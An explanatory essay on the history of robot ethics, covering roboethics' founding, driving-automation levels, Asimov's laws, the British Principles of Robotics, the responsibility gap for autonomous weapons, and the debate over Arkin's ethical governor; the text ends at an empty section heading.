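# Robot ethics and existential-risk AI safety: self-driving cars, military drones and what engineers do with ethical advice

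## How robot ethics began, and the terms it uses (2002–2011)

Robot ethics is the study of how people should design, build, sell and use robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined its first name, "roboethics", in 2002. Over the following decade a fairly small circle of engineers, philosophers, lawyers and theologians built the field through workshops, a European "roadmap" and a set of British principles. Its best-known subjects today are self-driving cars and armed drones, but the founders wrote more about humanoid helpers and robot toys. They deliberately limited themselves to machines they expected within about ten years.

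### Robots, autonomy and the loop

The standard engineering definition of a robot comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In its robotics vocabulary, ISO (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. ISO (2025) kept both definitions in its December draft of the next edition. A robot must therefore have some autonomy, so an arm that a person steers remotely through every movement counts only as a "robotic device".

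Read strictly, that would exclude a drone whose pilot on the ground makes every decision. Critics of military robots have used the word more broadly. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch counted everything from remote-controlled drones to fully autonomous machines as "robotic weapons".

An autonomous system is any machine that, once started, chooses some of its actions without a person deciding each one. An autonomous weapon is an autonomous system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) emphasizes that these weapons select targets by processing sensor data instead of relying on a person's input.

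Much of the argument about weapons uses the term "loop", borrowed from control engineering, for a repeating cycle in which a machine senses something, a decision follows, and the machine acts and senses the result. Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by the person's place in that cycle. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects and fires by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody gives any input. An operator who has, say, two seconds to cancel a strike is on the loop in name only, so Human Rights Watch counted weapons with such limited supervision as fully autonomous.

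The vocabulary of humans "in the loop" is older than the weapons debate and arguably suits it poorly. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the terms now mislead, and gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, including the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the management of speed and distance. The label depends on how someone defines the loop, and it sets no minimum standard for how much the person must understand or do. DiNapoli would drop it and ask how far people keep control of the whole system. That is the idea behind "meaningful human control", the requirement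 that people keep enough understanding and influence over a system to answer for what it does.

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards for the vehicle industry, first issued a finer scale for cars, its levels of driving automation, in 2014. The levels' current names are in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

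| Level | Name | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person, while software either steers or controls speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Software steers and controls speed; the person watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Software, under set conditions; the person must take over when asked |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Software, under set conditions, including bringing the car to a safe state if something fails |
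| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Software, wherever a person could drive |

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving for at least part of a trip, which means Level 3 and above. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who has to handle the situation when the software can't keep driving. This distinction has caused difficulty, and SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) presents a clearer statement of it as the main change in that year's revision. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4, as Božović (2026) explains in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

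Two details of SAE International's scheme matter for later arguments about blame. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. The scheme also assigns roles according to what the designers intended, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, however badly he performs it. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment, but from Level 3 upwards, avoiding crashes is part of the automated system's job.

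### Robot ethics and its neighbours

Several fields study moral questions about machines, and an automated car can illustrate how they differ. Robot ethics covers questions about the people around the car: whether the company should have put it on sale yet, what the company owes to pedestrians who never agreed to the experiment, and who pays after a crash. Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral rules or moral reasoning into the car's own decisions. AI ethics covers harms such as bias, loss of privacy and lack of accountability from AI systems in use, with or without a body. A typical case would be a pedestrian detector that misses children more often than adults. Existential-risk AI safety is research on preventing advanced AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Today's car hardly figures in it, except perhaps as a small example of software pursuing a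 badly specified objective.

These terms overlap, as the founders of roboethics recognized. They asked their readers whether roboethics meant the ethics of robots or the ethics of robot scientists, and answered that it meant the ethics of the scientists.

### From Sanremo to the Roadmap

Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, based this choice on the history of nuclear physics and genetic engineering. Practitioners in both fields had faced the ethics of their work only after "dramatic and troubling events" forced them to, when part of the public wanted to halt the applications. He expected robotics to face the same pressure, though it had the advantage that nothing terrible had happened yet.

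The theologian José María Galván had already spoken of "technoethics", the ethical dimension of technology in general, at a workshop on humanoid robots in Tokyo in 2001. Veruggio's word, "roboethics", was narrower, and he liked it because it recalled "bioethics". It had its public launch at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, which his organisation, Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics), held in Sanremo in early 2004 with a robotics laboratory from Pisa and a theological institute from Rome. Philosophers, jurists, sociologists and anthropologists met with roboticists for two days. In the same year the robotics society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, set up a technical committee on the subject. One of its members was Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who would soon try to write the laws of war into software.

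In 2005 EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, agreed to fund a working meeting. It took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006 and resulted in Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), a 42-page document that drew on contributions from more than 50 scientists and technologists. The organisers had picked participants partly for their previous work on roboethics and their interest in applied ethics, so the Roadmap is good evidence of what people already interested in the subject thought, but weak evidence about roboticists in general. The contributors said that they were not an official body and could not issue a declaration of principles.

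The contributors set two limits. The first was to look only ten years ahead, which was as far as they thought they could reasonably extrapolate from the robotics of 2006. They were more cautious than the engineers at EURON, which funded them and whose technical roadmap looked twenty years ahead. They considered it "premature" to discuss anything that depended on robots acquiring human functions such as consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity, and only hinted at it. For the same reason, they left out whether people would owe robots respect or rights, or would be wrong to treat them as slaves.

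*Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto's (2006) published account of the project, also limited its subject to "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users", excluding the robot's own "artificial ethics". They knew that some colleagues wanted to give robots moral rules, and that others thought robots might one day be moral beings at least equal to people. They replied that unless roboethics first took root in society, nobody would have the basis for putting an artificial ethics into a control system. This is plausible as a claim about institutions, but they gave little argument for it.

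The founders had read some of the literature on threats to human survival, but they did not name extinction among the topics they postponed, and the time horizon they chose left little room for it. Veruggio's 2005 paper opens its survey of the debate with two such warnings. The physicist Joseph Rotblat warned against intelligent machines that could copy themselves without control, and Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened "to make humans an endangered species". Veruggio classed both as "apocalyptic alarm", called such questions "plausible and justified, although sometimes put down in a very dramatic way", and moved on to economic disruption, health care, unequal access and war. The Roadmap's bibliography also includes a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later became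 the best-known academic voice on existential risk from AI.

The word "long-term" in these documents can mislead readers today. After Sanremo, the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui sorted the roboticists she had heard into three groups. Some were not interested in ethics, because they regarded their work as strictly technical and did not think it gave them any social or moral responsibility. Some cared about short-term questions, meaning whether a robot's behaviour was good or bad by prevailing values, for instance whether it treated people with respect or helped the elderly. Others cared about long-term questions such as the digital divide, the gap in access to technology between rich and poor countries or between young and old people. They wondered whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently, to make it more useful to poorer ones. In the AI debates of the 2020s, that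 would usually count as a present-day concern, and "long-term" would suggest superhuman machines.

The fuller version of Cerqui's scheme, in Veruggio's paper, includes a criticism of the short-term group, which tells good from bad by the values of contemporary industrialised countries, though other values are possible. Cerqui drew the scheme from two days of debate, and nobody recorded how many people held each view. The size of the indifferent group would be the most useful figure for judging whether ethical advice reaches engineers, but a symposium on ethics was a poor place to look for it.

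### What the Roadmap recommended

In most of the Roadmap, Veruggio and his contributors listed benefits, problems and recommendations for each type of robot, often in a few words each. The most concrete proposals are in the chapter on humanoids, which they treated as the general case because a humanoid combines nearly every problem that other robots raise. They recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. Robots should carry something like an aircraft's black box to record what they did, and should have identification and serial numbers, as cars do. Hardware and software keys should prevent illegal use, and encryption should protect personal data.

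These are sensible engineering requirements, and a designer could start on any of them without settling a philosophical dispute. The Roadmap addressed them to standards committees, but asked only for working groups to "study the possibility" of defining international rules for commercial robots.

Road vehicles got one line, in a list of outdoor robots, where "autonomous vehicles for humans or cargo transportation" appear between farm machinery and rescue robots. The problems listed for outdoor robots are over-exploitation of the planet, threats to other forms of life, technology addiction and the conversion of civilian machines to military or terrorist use. The list doesn't mention a car hitting someone. The contributors were surveying all of robotics in 42 pages, which partly excuses the omission. Still, a group that had confined itself to the next ten years more or less missed the application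 that would put the most robots among strangers in public.

They did better on military robots. Their entry covers autonomous tanks, intelligent missiles, remotely piloted bombers and robot soldiers. The benefits they listed include "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans", an argument Arkin later made. The problems include the difficulty of handling a chaotic battlefield, the question of who is liable for "misbehaviours or crimes", and the "unpredictability of machine behaviour from machine learning".

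The Roadmap also raises the last of these for household robots and humanoids. It says that a robot that learns from its surroundings and from the effects of its own actions may in some situations act in ways its designers cannot predict, and that one can foresee this without imagining conscious machines. This is close to the technical worry at the root of existential-risk AI safety, that people may not know what a trained system will do. The Roadmap treats it as a product-safety and liability problem, which it is at the scale of a single robot.

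The military recommendations are thin compared with that diagnosis. The contributors called for public debate, critical thinking among scientists in military-funded programmes, and working groups on compliance with international regulations, but proposed no limit on any type of weapon.

### Asimov's laws and the duties of people

The public already had a set of rules for robots, the three laws in science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". A robot must not hurt a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people, unless the order would break the first law. It must protect itself, as long as that breaks neither of the other laws. The Roadmap asked whether these laws could really become the ethics of robots and left the question open. Two later groups answered it in much the same way.

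Some objections to Asimov's laws are practical. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, ask how a robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, or obey every order when people themselves misunderstand instructions. The clause about inaction is the least practical. A delivery robot that took it literally would never finish a round, because there would always be a smoker or a jaywalker to protect. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, wrote that the robots of their day could not reliably recognise a human being, and often relied on heat or movement as a clue, let alone read anyone's intentions or follow an open-ended conversation.

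That last objection is weaker now that language models hold open-ended conversations and driverless taxis detect pedestrians well enough to carry paying passengers. But better perception doesn't settle what counts as harm, or which of two people a machine should protect when it can't protect both. Asimov's plots depend on such gaps, so he can hardly have meant the laws as a specification.

Murphy and Woods also noticed that robot makers were ignoring the laws. Militaries were arming robots, which violates the first law. The third law, which requires a robot to protect itself, should have been easy to accept because robots are expensive and their owners want to keep them. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to write software that stops a remotely driven machine from colliding with things, yet many expensive robots, including bomb-disposal models, lacked it. Murphy and Woods attribute this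 to the cost of the extra sensors and to customers who are "wildly overconfident" that nothing unusual will happen. The example is discouraging for anyone who hopes that engineers will adopt a safeguard once they know about it, because this one protected the buyer's own property and was still left out.

The deeper objection is that Asimov's laws make the robot responsible instead of the people behind it. In law a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever designed it, set it up or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods treat responsibility as a social practice in which others can demand an explanation and impose consequences if the explanation is poor, and a robot can't take part in that. Their own first law therefore forbids people to deploy a robot unless the combined system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.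 Their other two laws are worded as duties of the robot, but they are design requirements. A robot should respond to people according to their roles, and it should have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can pass control smoothly to somebody else. Murphy and Woods warned that abrupt handovers were already a known cause of failure in automated systems, and Level 3 cars have much the same problem.

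Murphy and Woods were also blunt about their own profession. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without getting all the permits it needed, and was stopped in Kansas. Murphy and Woods wrote that some research groups had developed a culture of preferring "forgiveness" to "permission". They repeated the call for black boxes and suggested that developers test themselves by asking what a panel of experts would say about their professionalism if it wrote up their robot after an accident.

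In Britain the same reasoning went into a document with official sponsors. In September 2010 two public research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, brought together people from technology, industry, law, social science and the arts, and the group drafted five Principles of Robotics. The engineering council put them online in 2011; the journal version of Boden and colleagues followed six years later with the text essentially unchanged. They wrote the rules for "those who design, sell and use robots". In short:

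1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Makers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
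5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The commentary on the rules is more specific than the rules. The group went further than existing law on weapons in one respect, by deleting a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into a robot, such as a taser against thieves. It left military robots alone because the national-security exception covers them. The group modelled the fifth rule on the British car register, which names a keeper for every vehicle. It thought robots should be more like cars than dogs, whose owners don't have to register, perhaps with an online licence naming both the manufacturer and the person who acquired the machine. This is similar to the Roadmap's identification numbers, but adds names.

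Alongside the rules, the group wrote seven messages to fellow roboticists, and in one it was frank about its motive. Bad practice "hurts us all", it wrote, and researchers who ignored it might lose the public's trust, as scientists working on genetically modified crops had. Veruggio had reasoned similarly about nuclear physics. Both groups were partly protecting robotics from public distrust. This doesn't make their advice wrong, but it may help explain why so little of it would have stopped anyone from building anything.

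The British Standards Institution incorporated the Principles into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. A 2015 paper by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI also cited them.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, a commentary on the rules about responsibility and safety, questioned the second rule. She accepted that the Principles make humans responsible, but asked what happens to that responsibility once a robot does what a person used to do. She suggested that existing law and ethics might need to develop, and that the rules might need to separate questions about design from questions about use. On the legal side, Boden and colleagues said that designer and user can share liability, that insurance can cover the rest, and that a register gives the injured person somewhere to start. A register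 is less help in assigning moral blame. The group conceded that robots may learn and adapt, and that users may make them do things their designers did not foresee, but still declared that one or more human beings would always be morally responsible for the result. Four years earlier, the Roadmap had listed assigning responsibility for the same kind of machine as an unsolved problem.

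## Armed robots: who is responsible, and can a machine obey the laws of war? (2004–2012)

Before the British group declared that some person is always morally responsible for what a robot does, two authors writing about machines that learn had argued that sometimes nobody is. One of them wrote about weapons, where the harm is deliberate killing and someone is legally expected to answer for it. In the same period, people also disagreed about whether software could follow the laws of war, perhaps better than soldiers do.

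Most of the weapons in these arguments were hypothetical. Pilots on the ground flew the armed drones of the period and decided when to fire. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) describes an exception, the Israeli Harpy. It circles until it detects a radar signal, looks the signal up in a database, and dives on the radar if the database doesn't list it as friendly. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon because nobody picks the particular target. It can't tell a radar on an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a school.

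### Distinction and proportionality

The two rules that matter most in this debate appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack can therefore be lawful even if the attacker knows it will probably kill civilians. Armies also issue rules of engagement, which are orders that state when troops on a particular mission may or must use force.

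Neither rule is easy to turn into a test. The Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who isn't a combatant, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) goes through the Red Cross's guidance on what counts as direct participation. The act has to be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to hurt people or things that the law protects. It has to cause the harm directly, in one causal step, and its purpose has to be to help one side at the other's expense. A man with a rifle in his doorway might be a fighter or might be guarding his family against looters. The guidance distinguishes these cases by his purpose, which a camera doesn't record.

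### The responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, questioned the ordinary rule that whoever makes or operates a machine is responsible for what it does. He thought the rule was fair only if that person could predict the machine's behaviour. The makers of machines that learn, for instance through neural networks, cannot do this, even in principle. Society could either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed.

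Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. The Australian philosopher imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There is no malfunction or confusion in the orders. The machine has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked whom to charge here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

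1. A just war requires that people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not fairly responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. The officer who sent it is not fairly responsible either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow applied this only to machines that form and revise their own goals and learn from experience. He thought the cruise missiles and torpedoes of 2007 raised no new ethical problem.

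He supported the first premise in two ways. He argued that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are owed an account of who killed them and why. He also argued that the laws of war would lose their force if there were nobody to prosecute. He accepted that nobody is to blame for some accidents, and objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

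The American lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Sharkey quotes, replied that trials are just one way of enforcing the laws of war, and that insisting on them could block machines that would harm fewer civilians. This is a serious problem for Sparrow, whose first premise would rule out even an autonomous weapon that halved civilian deaths, because of the deaths that remained. In that case, his argument about enforcement would count against him, and he would have to defend the premise on grounds of respect alone. Sharkey answered that weapons without a clear chain of accountability would probably endanger more civilians, but nobody had tested that prediction.

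Sparrow conceded that programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But he argued that if they have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer takes on the risk. And a weapon that learns may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compared the programmers of such a weapon to parents whose children have grown up and left home.

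A designer is arguably negligent if he releases a weapon that he knows will sometimes act unpredictably, even if he didn't foresee a particular massacre. Asaro holds that it is unethical in itself to deliberately design a system so that nobody is accountable for it. Still, a careless release is a lesser wrong than killing prisoners on purpose, so even a successful negligence case would leave part of the responsibility gap open. If the designers tested the weapon as well as anyone could, there may be no negligence case at all.

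The premise about the officer has drawn the most replies. Sparrow granted that officers answer for artillery shells that land off target, because they accept that risk when they give the order to fire. He thought the comparison failed for a weapon that picks its own targets, since the officer would be blamed for decisions he didn't control. But officers already answer for subordinates who make their own decisions. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the chain of command already spreads responsibility over many people.

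Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check": a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This deals with the unfairness to the officer, who has agreed to the terms, but it is less clear whether it makes him guilty or just a volunteer for punishment. Command responsibility has a different weakness, because it normally adds to the guilt of the soldier who fired, and with a machine there is no such soldier. Asaro also worries that unpredictable weapons could weaken the duty to supervise, because a commander could plausibly say that he had no way of knowing what they would do.

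Sparrow's premise about the machine assumes that punishment must make its object suffer, in a way that could move us to pity or remorse if we found we had punished the wrong one. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using a machine, which was to avoid risking anyone's life. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, in the online magazine The Gradient, examines this premise on its own. Someone who thinks that punishment requires only public condemnation or a change in behaviour, not suffering, can reject the premise, but it seems to hold for any weapon that an army could have bought in 2007.

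The four premises also require a machine that is independent enough to free its makers and users from blame, yet is not responsible itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the journal that published Sparrow's, rejects his argument as resting on an incoherent assumption. One can put the objection as a dilemma. If the machine makes its own decisions, it is hard to see why it isn't answerable for them, and if it doesn't, the decisions belong to the people who built and sent it.

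Sparrow's best defence is his comparison with child soldiers. They make real choices, their commanders don't fully control them, and we don't hold the children fully responsible. The comparison is a good one, but it may support a slightly different conclusion from the one he wanted. People severely blame the adults who send children to fight, and they blame them for sending the children at all. On that reading, the person who deploys a weapon nobody can control has already done wrong, whatever it goes on to do, so there is someone to blame.

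Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every shot would avoid the problem for a while. The manager of the US Army's main robotics programme, whom he contacted, was quick to say that this was the plan. Sparrow doubted that it would last, because air combat was getting too fast for human reactions, enemies would jam the radio link, and once one country dropped human approval, the others would have a strong incentive to follow.

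### Arkin's case for robots that behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist from the IEEE committee on roboethics, agreed with Sparrow that autonomous weapons were coming but drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he says the weapons will never be perfectly ethical but he is "convinced" they can behave more ethically than human soldiers.

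He gives six reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it isn't sure what it is looking at. It may eventually have better sensors than people, and it can combine information from many sources faster. It has no fear or anger. It needn't share the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working with soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence alone might restrain them.

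For evidence on how soldiers behave, Arkin relied on a mental-health survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. In it, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered anonymous questionnaires. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, this was the first survey in the series to ask about battlefield ethics. About 10% of respondents reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them, or damaging property, when it wasn't necessary. Fewer than half thought that noncombatants were owed dignity and respect (47% of soldiers, 38% of Marines), and 17% of all respondents thought that every noncombatant should be treated as an insurgent. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with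 high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

These numbers are troubling, and the link with anger fits Arkin's argument. But the survey supports only the half of it about people falling short, since it contains no information about robots. Most of the answers are about attitudes, and most of the mistreatment respondents admitted to was well short of killing. The survey also can't show what share of civilian deaths comes from rage or revenge. If most come from mistaken identity, or from strikes that commanders judged lawful, a calm machine would help only if it also saw better, which Arkin listed among the unsolved "daunting problems".

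Another figure he cites supports the opposite conclusion. In a US Army study from the Second World War, only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. Historians have disputed that figure, but if it is even roughly right, reluctance to kill is a common human trait that a robot would lack.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's group turned the idea into a design and then a prototype. Its main part is the ethical governor, software that sits between the program that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. The robot cannot carry out an attack unless the governor permits it. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe speeds.

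The robot's recognition software first labels each object, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, and attaches a certainty, λ. Before the mission, people set a minimum certainty, τ, for each label. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it may manoeuvre for a better look. The governor then converts what the robot has perceived, along with maps and mission data, into simple statements such as "target is inside the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility".

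Next it compares those statements with coded rules. Each rule has a logical formula, its legal source and a plain-language explanation for the operator. The laws of war are in a long-term store, where a change needs approval from two people. The day's rules of engagement are in a short-term store. The governor checks prohibitions first. One of them blocks the attack whenever the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. If no prohibition applies, the governor looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires an attack on this type of target. Arkin didn't want the robot to kill merely because killing was allowed, so it doesn't fire without such an order.

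The last step is the proportionality estimate. The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points, estimating casualties and damage for each. It discards any release point that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least "carnage", the programmers' word for the total. It then checks that total against a table that sets the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the harm is too great, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

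The whole test comes down to four conditions, all of which have to hold:

permission to fire = (λ ≥ τ) and (no prohibition is true) and (at least one obligation is true) and (some weapon and release point keep the harm within the limit)

If any condition fails, the governor vetoes the attack, the robot carries on with its mission, and the software reports the rule responsible.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a second component, the responsibility advisor, as an answer to Sparrow. It lets a person overrule the result. A single operator can stop an attack immediately, but forcing an attack that the governor has vetoed takes two people, ideally the operator and a superior. The screen shows and explains each rule they are about to break, and they have to tick each one off. The software logs the override and notifies military lawyers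 and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

The designers implemented both overrides with one logical operation, exclusive or, which reverses whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, this could permit an attack that both the operator and the governor had tried to stop. If an operator cancels an attack and the governor then withdraws permission because the target has moved next to a hospital, the operator's override, still in effect, would reverse the governor's refusal. The rule requiring two people should catch this, but the designers would have to make sure that it did.

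The advisor also works before the mission. The operator enters his name, military ID and date of last training, and chooses a mission that a commander has approved. He accepts each obligation in turn, then any prohibition that has changed since his training, and types his name to accept responsibility. He must also confirm that he has read expert verdicts on similar past missions, which gives ethicists a role in the design.

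This is a reasonable response to the part of the gap that comes from vague chains of command. Arkin and colleagues also answered Matthias directly. They allowed no neural networks or similar learning methods in the ethical components and no changes to the rules during a mission, so a person could always inspect what the machine would treat as forbidden. But that guarantee doesn't cover the recognition software. Image recognition now relies almost entirely on trained neural networks, the kind of machine Matthias was worried about, so an operator who has read and accepted every rule still can't foresee when the software will mistake a wedding party for a gathering of troops.

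### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, their own robot simulator, with a simulated drone that attacked any enemy it identified unless the governor stopped it. In one scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy inside an approved kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The researchers set military necessity at 2 out of 5, which allows only low collateral damage.

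The convoy is correctly identified and no prohibition applies yet. The mission orders require attacks on enemy convoys, so there is an obligation to attack. The governor then chooses a weapon. In the researchers' invented figures, a Hellfire has a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy and the bomb has a 90% chance, but the bomb damages buildings within 500 feet and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. Dropped from one release point, the bomb would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Dropped from others, it would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a level 2 target. The software keeps searching until it finds a point that spares both buildings. Anyone in the taxi may still die, but the governor counts this as low collateral damage and lets the drone drop the bomb.

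The code does what its designers intended, and the search for a better release point is useful. But people made the hard choices before the simulation began. They marked which building was a hospital, rated the convoy at 2, and decided that a convoy with that rating justified risking a death in a taxi. If a commander had rated the convoy at 5, the same table would have permitted high collateral damage.

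Another scenario re-enacted a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The governor held fire too, matching the correct human decision, because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

To test the responsibility advisor, Arkin and colleagues added a case that people had probably handled wrongly. In a video from an Apache helicopter, the crew shoots three insurgents who are planting a bomb and then, on instructions, kills the wounded survivor. In the test, a team member posing as a new user received the correct warnings about prisoners and the wounded before a similar drone mission. The researchers left it to later experiments to find out whether such warnings change what soldiers do. The advisor was only partly built at the time, and they said that their rules were a proof of concept and not meant for a battlefield.

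### Sensing, judgement and dignity

Sharkey thought Arkin had skipped the difficult part. He wrote that the governor was a "back-end system" that relied entirely on other people's future inventions to identify what was in front of it. It could not itself distinguish a granny in a wheelchair from a tank. He also wrote that it had no inference engine, which was an overstatement because the prototype contained a simple logic interpreter. But his main point was correct, and Arkin's group had itself called accurate target discrimination a "major assumption" of their research.

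Sharkey listed three things that robots lacked and would need in order to distinguish civilians from combatants. The first was adequate sensing. He noted that British teenagers could beat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. The second was a definition of a civilian that a programmer could put into code. The third was common sense about the situation. Human Rights Watch made a similar point in 2012, arguing that a soldier tells a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by understanding their intentions.

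The sensing objection is now the most dated. Sharkey expected machines to achieve limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, and machine vision has advanced far faster. Trained networks have also weakened the second point, because they learn categories from examples rather than from a written definition. Intentions remain difficult for both machines and people to judge, and enemies in a war have good reason to disguise them.

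Arkin's answer to all three was that the robot should be cautious. A robot that doesn't fear for its own life can wait, move closer or let a suspect go, where a nervous soldier might shoot. This is probably his strongest argument, but it depends on λ being accurate, because a recognition system that assigns high confidence to a wrong identification can pass even a high threshold.

On proportionality, Sharkey separated an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim point that do the least damage, and the US military already had software for that, called "bugsplat". The hard problem is whether to attack at all, given what the attack is worth and whom it will kill. If 200 children are in a nearby school, better software may reduce the deaths to 50, but somebody still has to decide whether the target justifies killing 50 children. The governor solves the easy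 problem and looks up the answer to the hard one in a table. Arkin could fairly reply that this is by design, because his architecture makes named people write the rules and accept them before each mission. But they accept the rules in general terms, before they can see a particular case such as the taxi.

Sharkey also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin had proposed a "guilt" function, a number that rises each time a person tells the system it has committed a violation. The weapon stops firing when the number passes a set limit. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and suggested "weapons disabler" as a more honest name. He feared that officers and politicians who heard about robots with guilt and compassion would think the moral problem nearly solved. The mechanism seems worth having under any name. To reduce misconduct by soldiers, Sharkey would spend the money on training them better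 in ethics and monitoring them more closely.

Asaro argued that even if a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard, that would not settle whether it ought to make them. He compared killing in war with a criminal trial. A defendant has a right to have people consider the evidence, hear conflicting interpretations and ask whether the rule fits the case, and it would be unacceptable to replace them with a program, however few errors it made. In the same way, he argued, a person must make an informed decision about every use of lethal force. Otherwise the killing is arbitrary, and the law has treated the victim's life as something to process.

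This objection concerns the dignity of the person killed, so better sensors don't answer it. But a civilian under fire might well prefer whichever attacker is less likely to kill her, and few soldiers shelling a tree line consider the individuals in it. Asaro admitted that mines and some missiles already kill without a specific human decision. He also saw that having a human present is not enough, because a poorly trained person who approves a stream of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton". Diplomats later debated much the same worry under the name of meaningful human control.

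Arkin does not directly answer this objection in his published case, because he measures success in civilian lives and property saved. He has argued elsewhere that, to a roboticist, autonomy just means delegating decisions to a machine that a person has already programmed, so humans are still in charge at the highest level. Asaro's objection is about what people may delegate, so the two would probably still disagree even if every technical problem were solved.

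### Who paid for the work, and whether anyone used it

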